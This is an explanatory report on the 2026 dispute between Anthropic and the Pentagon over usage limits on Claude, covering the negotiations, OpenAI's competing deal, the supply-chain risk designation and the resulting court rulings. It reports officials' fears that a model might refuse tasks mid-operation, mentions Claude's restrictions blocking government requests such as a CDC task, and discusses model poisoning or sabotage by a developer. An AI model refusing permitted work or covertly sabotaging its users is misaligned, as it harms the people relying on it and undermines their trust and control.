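Anthropic has its own ties to these circles. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Dario Amodei thanked Ben Buchanan, Biden's former special adviser on AI, and Richard Fontaine in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that has received Open Philanthropy grants, and sits on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board.

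These links show access, which is easier to document than influence, and they don't show that everyone involved thinks alike. Paul Scharre, a vice president at Fontaine's think tank, led the Pentagon team that wrote the first policy on autonomous weapons. In an October 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, he told Rodriguez that there is no arms race in AI spending, which he put at about 1% of the Pentagon's budget. He thinks it matters more which armed forces learn to use the technology well. He considers a ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic, but he worries about "flash wars" that escalate faster than people can stop them.

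The network had most of its success under Biden. Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 and Biden's national security memorandum on AI in June 2026. Some safety writing still reaches the top of the government. According to Rodriguez, Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors about how a race with China could end in disaster.

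## The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" and Anthropic's refusal

Until early 2026 Anthropic had roughly the arrangement Amodei wanted, in which the military used Claude for classified work and the company kept its conditions on use. The arrangement ended within eight weeks. In January Hegseth decided that AI suppliers could set no limits beyond the law. In February Anthropic refused to give up two of its limits, and in early March the Pentagon formally labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Palmer Luckey has compared the episode to Google's exit from Maven, but Google chose to leave, whereas Anthropic asked to keep supplying the military under its conditions and lost the work because the Pentagon rejected them.

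### The limits the Pentagon first accepted

The Trump administration inherited Anthropic's conditions and then renewed them. Dean Ball, a former White House official and the main staff author of the administration's AI Action Plan, gave the history in an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026). In the summer of 2024, the Biden administration agreed to a contract for classified use that ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, among other things. A year later, the Pentagon expanded the deal and kept very similar limits. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced this expansion, an award of up to $200 million, that July.

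Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, took over the AI portfolio that August and read the contracts. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do", including a ban on using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes. Michael blamed Biden's officials for the terms, although his own department had renewed the deal a month before he took over the portfolio.

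He then spent about three months presenting scenarios to Anthropic. In one, hundreds of drones attack a base at night while the troops are asleep, and only an automated laser can react fast enough. In another, the defenders have 90 seconds to respond to a hypersonic missile. By his account, Anthropic offered an exception each time, and he decided that exceptions would never be enough because nobody could predict everything a department of three million people might need. He asked for all lawful uses instead.

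The two sides still disagree about one of these conversations, in early December. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, that Amodei had wanted officials to check with Anthropic during a missile attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said that every draft it proposed had allowed missile defence. Michael says 20 people in the room could confirm his version. Ezra Klein, who interviewed Ball for The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* (2026), had heard from people in the same room that it never happened. The dispute matters less than its intensity suggests, because the two sides no longer disagreed about this scenario by February, when Amodei told Hegseth that Claude could automate missile defence.

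In early January, American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in a raid that used Claude through Palantir's software. Someone at Anthropic later discussed the raid with a Palantir executive, who took the inquiry as disapproval and alerted the Pentagon. Anthropic says the conversation was routine and technical. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael said he had imagined the software refusing a task during "the next fight like this one". He said that was when the Pentagon's leaders realized how much they depended on one supplier.

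### The January memo

On 9 January Hegseth made what Michael had been asking of Anthropic a requirement for all AI suppliers. In the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a six-page memo, he ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. The department was to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". According to Defense One (2026), this meant AI would have to meet only the legal standard that covers all military force.

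Most of the memo is about speed. Hegseth wanted soldiers to have new models within 30 days of public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also barred models with ideological "tuning". In a speech at SpaceX that month, he promised that the department's AI "will not be woke" (Angelo, 2026, *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to 'woke AI' startup Anthropic*).

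Hegseth set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not found in a statute, and he listed testing and certification among the "blockers." Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, but it is unclear whether the board could waive one of its weapons reviews. Still, a supplier told to rely on existing rules had some reason to question whether those rules would remain in force.

### The ultimatum and the refusal

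Hegseth summoned Amodei to the Pentagon on 24 February and brought his deputy, two under secretaries and the department's top lawyer. He gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was threatening either to declare the company a supply-chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. A senior official said the aim would be to make Anthropic adapt Claude to the military's needs without any safeguards. Another admitted that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now".

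Amodei (2026) refused two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He continued to rule out two uses of Claude, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. He offered to keep supplying Claude on those terms, or to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred.

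He also called the threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. The remedies do conflict, because one would remove Claude and the other would force Anthropic to keep supplying it. But a supplier can be a danger because it is essential, which is what had frightened Michael.

By this point Anthropic had given up many of its older restrictions. PPC Land reported that Amodei told CBS News the company accepted about 98 to 99 per cent of uses. Nobody can check that figure, and refusing even fewer uses would not have satisfied Hegseth, who objected to any supplier having the right to refuse. The money mattered little to Anthropic. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake by threatening Anthropic* compared the $200 million contract with the $18 billion in revenue the company was projected to earn in 2026.

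According to Klein, the talks failed over one clause, which banned using Claude to analyse commercial data collected in bulk. Michael was ready to sign if Anthropic deleted it.

On Friday 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote in a post quoted in Firstpost's *'Unprecedented': Anthropic responds to Hegseth's directive calling company a 'supply chain risk'*. Hegseth then published his own post, which *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (Peacock, 2026) reproduces in full. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

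### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached a deal for classified work that same evening. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. Tech Policy Press found this perplexing, since the first two looked just like the demands over which Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon had failed.

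OpenAI's contract language is looser than the red lines. The company accepted "all lawful purposes" and agreed that its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy "requires human control". But Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so this clause may forbid very little. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing, even if officials later change them, but this provision adds no restrictions beyond those rules.

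OpenAI relies more on engineering. It runs its models only on cloud servers, keeps control of its own safety software, and has security-cleared engineers work alongside users. A drone that has lost its data link cannot use a model in a data centre, so the cloud rule hinders some autonomous weapons. But the rule would not stop a model from choosing targets and sending them to weapons over a working link.

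The surveillance terms drew the most criticism. The original text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but American law often does not count purchased data as private. On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording that covers "commercially acquired" information and said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a separate agreement. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded that the first version had "left legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) reported that the two sides had not yet formally signed the revision on 3 March. In the view of The Intercept (2026), OpenAI's explanations that week had only raised more doubts.

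| Use | Anthropic's position in February | OpenAI's published terms after 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, including by analysing bulk commercial data | No intentional surveillance, including with purchased data, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons for now, except missile defence and similar uses | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires a human |
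| High-stakes automated decisions | Not in dispute | None where the same rules require a human |
| Foreign intelligence | Allowed | The NSA and similar agencies need a new agreement |

OpenAI claimed that its deal had more guardrails than Anthropic's. The wording of its revised surveillance clause is close to that of the clause Michael reportedly wanted Anthropic to delete. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could allow an analyst to gather everyone's data for some other reason and then find Americans in it. The full contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how its clauses affect one another.

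It is also unclear why the Pentagon gave OpenAI terms so close to those it had refused Anthropic. One explanation is that OpenAI tied its limits to existing law and so conceded the principle. Another is that the officials got on better with OpenAI. Luckey leaned towards this view in Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic*, where he said that somebody could probably have won "something equivalent to those policies" by asking in the right way. That is hard to reconcile with his view that the Pentagon could never accept such policies on principle.

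### The designation

The Pentagon's formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March, and it was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026) explained in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude in work done directly under Pentagon contracts. The letter cited section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which requires the secretary to use the least restrictive means of protecting the supply chain. Anthropic had said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it would challenge any designation in court, and it soon did.

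The difference in scope between Hegseth's post and the letter decided whether Anthropic could survive. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the cloud servers that Anthropic depends on, and all three work for the Pentagon. If they had obeyed the post as written, Anthropic would have had almost nowhere to run its models. Under the letter, Microsoft's staff could use Claude for anything except Pentagon contracts. Ball pointed out that even this limit is unclear, because the Pentagon also buys Windows and Word.

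Until then the government had kept this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries, such as China's Huawei, and had never publicly applied it to an American one. Brianna Rosen of Oxford University noted in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the Pentagon could have ended the contract or invited new bids. She saw no public evidence that a dispute over contract terms was comparable to foreign sabotage.

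Amodei apologised on 5 March for the angry tone of a leaked internal post and offered to supply Claude at nominal cost until the Pentagon replaced it.

### How the government enforced the ban

The Pentagon kept using Claude in the war with Iran, which began the day after Hegseth's post. Michael said in March that he would extend the six-month limit for sensitive operations if necessary.

The Pentagon handled contractors more erratically. In mid-July the Air Force warned many of the largest to remove Anthropic's products from all software for weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing their Pentagon business. Within a month it told them to disregard the warning for now, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

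The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, kept using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos they would struggle to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. They were also testing whether it could break into well-protected foreign networks. One recently departed official said that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament".

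This is difficult to reconcile with the designation. If Anthropic might sabotage American systems, the agency that searches those systems for vulnerabilities should be the last to use its model. A defender of the Pentagon could answer that the danger is a model failing during combat, and that a failed software scan kills nobody. That distinction makes sense, but it justifies only keeping Claude out of certain jobs, which a narrower rule could have done.

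Elsewhere the replacement went ahead. On 10 September Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other suppliers, and that it had moved all of Maven months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he expected the rest to follow by the end of September. Michael, who is not a neutral judge, said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. Another official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, but blamed the restrictions on those systems, such as the lack of AI agents, more than the models.

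The Pentagon took a little over six months to replace a supplier it had called indispensable. As with Maven, one company could not deny the military a capability for long. It is again hard to judge whether the new suppliers are less careful, since OpenAI's published limits resemble Anthropic's and the rest of the contracts are secret.

### Who may set the limits

Luckey argued against Anthropic mainly on democratic grounds. In a post quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the armed forces. He said in an interview described by Angelo (2026), in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, that a supplier that applies standards beyond the law's requirements in deciding whom to work with wants a "corporatocracy". David Ulevitch of Andreessen Horowitz told Hoffman (2026), in *Tech CEOs need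 to leave their 'God complex' behind*, that he would never want to be the person officers must call before they press a button. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, similarly argued in *Big Tech wants the final say in national security. That's a problem* that only people accountable to the public should make decisions about military technology.

This argument has considerable merit. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and for a time his company made the only model available on classified networks, so its terms applied to the whole military. Even Ball, who condemned the punishment, thought a ban on autonomous weapons "feels like a public policy more than it feels like a contract term" and agreed that political leaders, not Amodei, should decide when such weapons are ready.

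But refusing to sell something is different from governing. The elected government was free to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, and it eventually did. It had also agreed to those terms twice, under presidents of both parties. Anthropic had the most power to dictate terms while it had no rivals on classified networks, and the best way to reduce that power was to bring in rivals, as Michael was already doing.

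The argument also treats "the elected government" as a single actor. But with so little legislation on military AI, the Pentagon's own lawyers would usually decide what is lawful. Ball said the administration's position was that it decides what is lawful until a court or someone else stops it. Specialists in procurement law told him that the phrase "any lawful use" was abnormal. A missile contract does not state that the buyer may use the missile for all lawful purposes.

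Luckey also objected on practical grounds that supplier limits depend on terms nobody can define precisely. He asked whether a company that allows autonomous weapons only for defence would allow them to defend a ship during an offensive. He also warned of a "patchwork" in which officers would have to check each plan against five companies' different rules. The patchwork would be a nuisance, but setting the same limits for every supplier would solve it as well as having no limits. His point about definitions is fair, but officials have worked with equally loose terms in Directive 3000.09 since 2012.

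Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, made a harsher argument, starting from Amodei's own comparison of advanced chips to nuclear weapons. If AI is that powerful, Thompson wrote, no government would tolerate a private company keeping control of it, so Anthropic must accept a subordinate place or face destruction. He admitted that today's models are nowhere near that powerful and said he did not want the company destroyed. The nuclear comparison also points to a different remedy, legislation, which Congress passed in 1946 when the United States decided that atomic energy was too dangerous to leave in private hands.

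### Could a supplier's limits cause a mission to fail?

Michael mainly feared that a model might refuse an order in the middle of an operation, or that a hostile developer might "poison the model" so that it misled its users. He said in a podcast interview that he wanted a partner who would not "wig out in the middle", according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

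Software that stops working under fire endangers soldiers whatever the cause. That is a serious concern but a poor argument for changing the contract, because a language model's refusals depend on how its developer trained it and what filters surround it, and a clause allowing any lawful use changes neither. OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its safety software and may update the filters that watch for forbidden uses, so it has the same technical power to block a task that Michael feared in Anthropic's hands. Sabotage is also a risk with any supplier, and nobody has shown that Anthropic attempted it.

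The better remedy is to have several suppliers, so that a refusal by one is only an inconvenience. Michael himself pointed to this when he said that relying on one model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic".

His claim that exceptions can never work is also too strong. Directive 3000.09 already exempts supervised defences against sudden attack from senior review as a category, so nobody has to ask permission case by case. Both of his best-known scenarios involve shooting down incoming weapons, a use of automation that few people object to. They have little bearing on a swarm sent to hunt people in a town, which is closer to what Anthropic wanted to rule out.

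### Reliability and the gap in the law

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two exceptions. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because the technology was "simply not reliable enough", though he thought they might one day prove critical to national defence. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to help improve the technology. The company later argued in court that it had never tested Claude for such work, according to The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*.

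A manufacturer usually knows its product's faults better than the buyer does, and would share the blame if a weapon using it hit a school. The Pentagon could reply that its directive already requires realistic testing before any such weapon is fielded, and that an unreliable model would fail those tests. But Hegseth had halved the staff of the operational testing office the year before, which weakens that reply.

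Amodei objected to the law on surveillance because, as he had argued in his January essay, AI makes practical the kinds of surveillance that used to take too many people. Ball, who agrees with him, gave the example of a free weather app whose owner sells records of where its users go. The government can buy such data without asking a judge. On the shortage of people, Ball recalled one agency's estimate that it would need eight million analysts to process everything it collected in a year.

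Michael called the issue a "red herring". He said that domestic surveillance is the job of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, and that AI companies themselves buy databases and scrape the internet on a huge scale. The comparison is weak, because a company that trains a model on web pages cannot arrest the people who wrote them. The Pentagon also includes the NSA, which has a history of interpreting its legal powers broadly. And if the Pentagon does not want to do these things, it would lose little beyond the principle by accepting a clause that forbids them.

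Anthropic's clause might not have achieved much either. Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten is widely read in the AI safety community, argued in *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* that the company could not rely on the law, because an illegal use would probably be too secret to challenge in court. He acknowledged in a footnote that the same secrecy would make it hard to sue over a broken contract. The exceptions also protected only Americans. Rosen noted that neither company's agreement ruled out mass surveillance of foreigners, a practice that has worried allied governments since Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013.

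Political scientist Henry Farrell thought both sides were distracted by robot armies. In Programmable Mutter's *AI is a bureaucratic technology. So is fighting war*, he wrote that the bureaucratic work of war mattered more, such as using software to sort targets or files on citizens. Anthropic's terms, like OpenAI's, would have permitted most of that work.

### How the camps divided

Defence investors mostly sided with the Pentagon, but free-market advocates did not. Gizmodo's *'Corporate Murder'* quoted Ball, a Republican, asking how much longer the republic could last in its present state. He did not object to the Pentagon walking away from a contract, but he was alarmed that a government would try to destroy a company for declining its terms, which he considered an attack on private property. He also said that foreign customers trust Microsoft because it is separate from the American state,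 and would trust it less if companies had to obey the government. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, argued similarly in *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026) that the label "weakens free enterprise".

OpenAI, which gained the most from Anthropic's removal, also told the government that it opposed the designation. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer there, resigned over the company's deal, saying that surveillance and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got".

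Almost all safety writers defended Anthropic, though not always because of its stance on weapons. Alexander expected autonomous weapons to arrive anyway and would not have chosen this fight, but he wanted Anthropic to survive because he considered it the most safety-conscious developer. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, thought even the narrow version of the designation was illegal.

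Hegseth had mocked the company's "defective altruism". In the most popular reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, a member said they had "never been more proud" to belong to the movement. Others there were less sure, and one pointed out that Anthropic did not object to killer robots in principle. Another asked what the company had gained by "leading from the front" if a rival could sign a deal within hours of its removal.

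Ball made a related criticism, that Anthropic had rushed into classified work in 2024, when Claude could not yet do much of interest. He said he would have withheld the technology until Congress passed protections. Klein objected that the Pentagon would then have used a company people trusted less. Ball answered that no other company took the business for two years. OpenAI's account partly supports him, since the company says it stayed away at first because its safeguards were not ready. If so, the argument that another company would have replaced Anthropic was weaker when Anthropic chose to supply the military than when it refused the Pentagon's demand.

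In *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026), Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier trusted neither side. They called Amodei's stand "primarily posturing" by a company that markets itself as the ethical choice and had already partnered with Palantir. They thought that a military that buys hand grenades may reasonably want AI without ethical limits, and that it could easily switch suppliers because the leading models were so alike. They condemned only the Pentagon's "vindictive threats". Anthropic's reputation probably did benefit, but a company that only wanted publicity is unlikely to have risked losing its cloud providers.

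Their proposed remedy was new legislation on surveillance, autonomous weapons and procurement. Amodei largely agrees, and told an interviewer that in the long run setting these limits is "Congress's job". Ball warned that people in Washington would misunderstand Amodei, because they take "the long run" to mean ten or fifteen years and he means about one.

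## The lawsuits over the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

Anthropic sued the Pentagon in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March 2026. It won the San Francisco case in August and lost the Washington case in September. The judges applied different laws, so the rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, but the judges did disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Both courts ruled on what the government may do to a supplier that refuses to provide AI for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, not on whether the military should use AI for those purposes.

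### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Congress passed the older one, section 3252, in 2010 because it feared that a globalised computer industry had left the Pentagon open to attack. The law is aimed at "an adversary" who might sabotage a national security system, add harmful functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A company can challenge a designation under this law in an ordinary federal trial court.

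The newer law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition uses "any person" where the older law uses "an adversary", and "otherwise manipulate" where the older law uses "otherwise subvert". It can also reach further, since an exclusion under the 2018 act could extend to all federal contracts, according to Lawfare, which knew of only one publicly reported use of either law before this dispute. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explained that a company has 60 days to challenge such an exclusion and must file in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). Anthropic therefore had to win both cases to remove the label.

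The two courts differed from the start. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures before her. On 8 April three judges in Washington refused a similar request. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, in the conservative magazine National Review, argued that the refusal did not endorse Hegseth and called the label "plain old bullying". But at the hearing in May, two of the three judges doubted that they could second-guess him. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic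 Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gave her final ruling on 27 August. It covered three measures: President Trump's order that every agency stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth's post forbidding military contractors to do any business with the company, and the designation under section 3252.

She first found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. A company that claims retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

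The evidence of motive came mostly from the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, wrote in the four-page memo justifying the designation that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin answered that the two limits had been in force for two years without anyone recording a supply-chain concern. She also cited an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, in which he wrote, "I think we are very close here."

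Lin also relied on timing, which is weaker evidence. The punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement, but that statement was also Anthropic's refusal, and Hegseth had already set a deadline for the following day. The dates fit a contract dispute as well as they fit retaliation. The memo is stronger evidence of retaliation, since a company's remarks to journalists are little indication of whether it will sabotage its software. At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

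Second, she found that the government had denied Anthropic due process under the Fifth Amendment. Officials must normally give a company notice and a chance to respond before they label it a danger and take away its right to compete for federal work. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued.

Lin thought this mattered because the company could have corrected a basic error. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that, once the Pentagon installs a model, the company cannot access, change or switch it off, or see what users type. Installed models do not change on their own, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before anyone uses it. The government's lawyers later dropped the claim that Anthropic might shut Claude down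 mid-operation and argued instead that it might "poison" a future version.

Lin held that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not a company's open insistence on a contract term. Hegseth had also skipped the law's safeguards. He had to tell Congress which less drastic measures he had considered, but his letters discussed none. The Pentagon's rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He dated it 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome.

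Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's order to contractors, which the government conceded had no statutory basis. She also granted a permanent injunction, which Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described as blocking Trump's government-wide ban too. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his powers. The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude and lawfully switch to another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch.

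### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, and Rao, who joined it.

Katsas gave the key words of the definition their dictionary meanings. He read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade group CCIA. On that reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating the model's design to deny a function. Katsas had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but he wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

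The majority drew much of its evidence from Michael, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026):

- Anthropic had refused to allow all lawful uses.
- It could change Claude's guardrails and model weights.
- One of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad, apparently the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro.

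The judges added that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Anthropic repeated that it had no remote "kill switch". Katsas replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". This reply is a good answer to part of Lin's reasoning. Nobody can tamper with a frozen model, but it falls behind within months, so the Pentagon depends on what Anthropic trains next, but not blindly, because it tests each version and decides whether to install it.

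The rest of the evidence is weaker. Lin had examined a 2025 refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that the government's lawyers repeatedly cited. The agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude, not the version built for national security work, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Lin also found that the two disputed limits existed only in the contract for military users, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to Claude's use in the raid.

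Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" Anthropic might interfere (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*), without having to decide whether interference was likely. He also accepted Hegseth's "clean break" as a substitute for examining each contractor's uses of Claude. Because he held that judges owe officials more deference on national security, a modest record was enough.

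The majority gave the Pentagon similar latitude on procedure. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, heard its objections and rejected them on 3 June. The judges concluded that the lack of earlier notice had done no harm, and that the need to act quickly justified hearing the company afterwards. Five weeks before, in a case that Lin cited, the same court had faulted the Pentagon for labelling Hesai a "Chinese military company" without first hearing its objections. Urgency was supposed to distinguish Anthropic's case, but the Pentagon had given itself six months to remove Claude and was using it in a war. Its lawyers could argue that a long removal is a reason to start early, but that does not explain why the Pentagon, which was already emailing Anthropic's executives, could not first take a week to hear from the company.

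Katsas agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but he found that the Pentagon had excluded the company because it refused an essential contract term, not because it favoured regulation. He had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. The two courts' findings on motive can be partly reconciled, because the D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which a buyer might want for ordinary reasons, while Lin also reviewed a ban that reached agencies with no military role. But Lin found the section 3252 designation retaliatory too, and that designation rested on much the same reasoning by Michael as the exclusion did.

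Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, an appointee of George H. W. Bush, dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should be read in light of the nearby statutory terms "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so covers only subversive acts carried out by deception. She did not think Congress meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would likewise have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the label.

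The case is close on the wording alone. Judges often interpret a general word at the end of a list by the words before it, which supports Henderson's position. But the list also includes "extract data", which need not involve malice, and Congress chose "any person" in 2018 although an existing law said "an adversary".

The consequences support Henderson's position. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. OpenAI kept full discretion over its own safety software in its Pentagon deal, so Katsas's definition seems to cover OpenAI too, and the company is safe mainly because Hegseth has no dispute with it. The secretary must still find that nothing less drastic would work, as a defender of the ruling could point out, but that check is weak if wanting a clean break is enough to satisfy it.

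The ruling also makes it riskier for AI developers to sell to the Pentagon with conditions. A developer that does so may now be labeled a national security risk if the Pentagon later objects to those conditions, even if the Pentagon agreed to them at first, while a developer that never sells to the Pentagon has few military contracts to lose.

### Which restrictions stand

| Measure | What it did | Status after both rulings |
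|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products | Blocked |
| Hegseth's order of 27 February | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Blocked |
| Designation under section 3252 | Excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon's national security systems | Set aside |
| Designation under the 2018 act | Excludes Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for it | In force |

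The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems, and contractors cannot use it in their work for the department. Civilian agencies can use it, and contractors can use it in their other business. Anthropic had told Lin that the measures she was reviewing could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The broadest measure, which threatened Anthropic's sales to any company with military work, is no longer in force.

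For the Pentagon itself, the September ruling confirmed more than it changed, since most of its classified work had already moved to other suppliers.

### The outside briefs

Outsiders can give a court their views on a case by filing an amicus, or "friend of the court", brief. The Clearinghouse's docket lists fifteen briefs for Anthropic and one for the Pentagon in the main round in Washington in April. The Pentagon still won, so the briefs are more useful for seeing who cared about the case than for predicting how judges would rule. The table combines that docket with Law360's list of the San Francisco briefs and the briefs that Lin cited.

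| Filers | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Technology industry | Trade associations; ACT, which represents app developers | TechNet, CCIA and two other trade groups; ACT |
| AI company employees | 38 people from major companies | Employees of OpenAI and Google |
| Military and security veterans | Former service secretaries; former national security officials | The same groups, retired senior officers, and former defense secretary Leon Panetta |
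| Civil libertarians | The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) and allies | FIRE, the Cato Institute, the Electronic Frontier Foundation; the ACLU with the Center for Democracy & Technology |
| Religious groups | Catholic theologians and ethicists | The same theologians; Faith Family Technology Network |
| Unions and campaigners | A federal employees' union; human rights and technology justice groups | A teachers' union, alongside ethical investors |
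| Supporters of the government | None listed | Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute |

Others who filed in Washington included 149 former judges, a taxpayers' group, and a group of technology writers and think tanks that included Dean Ball, the former Trump official.

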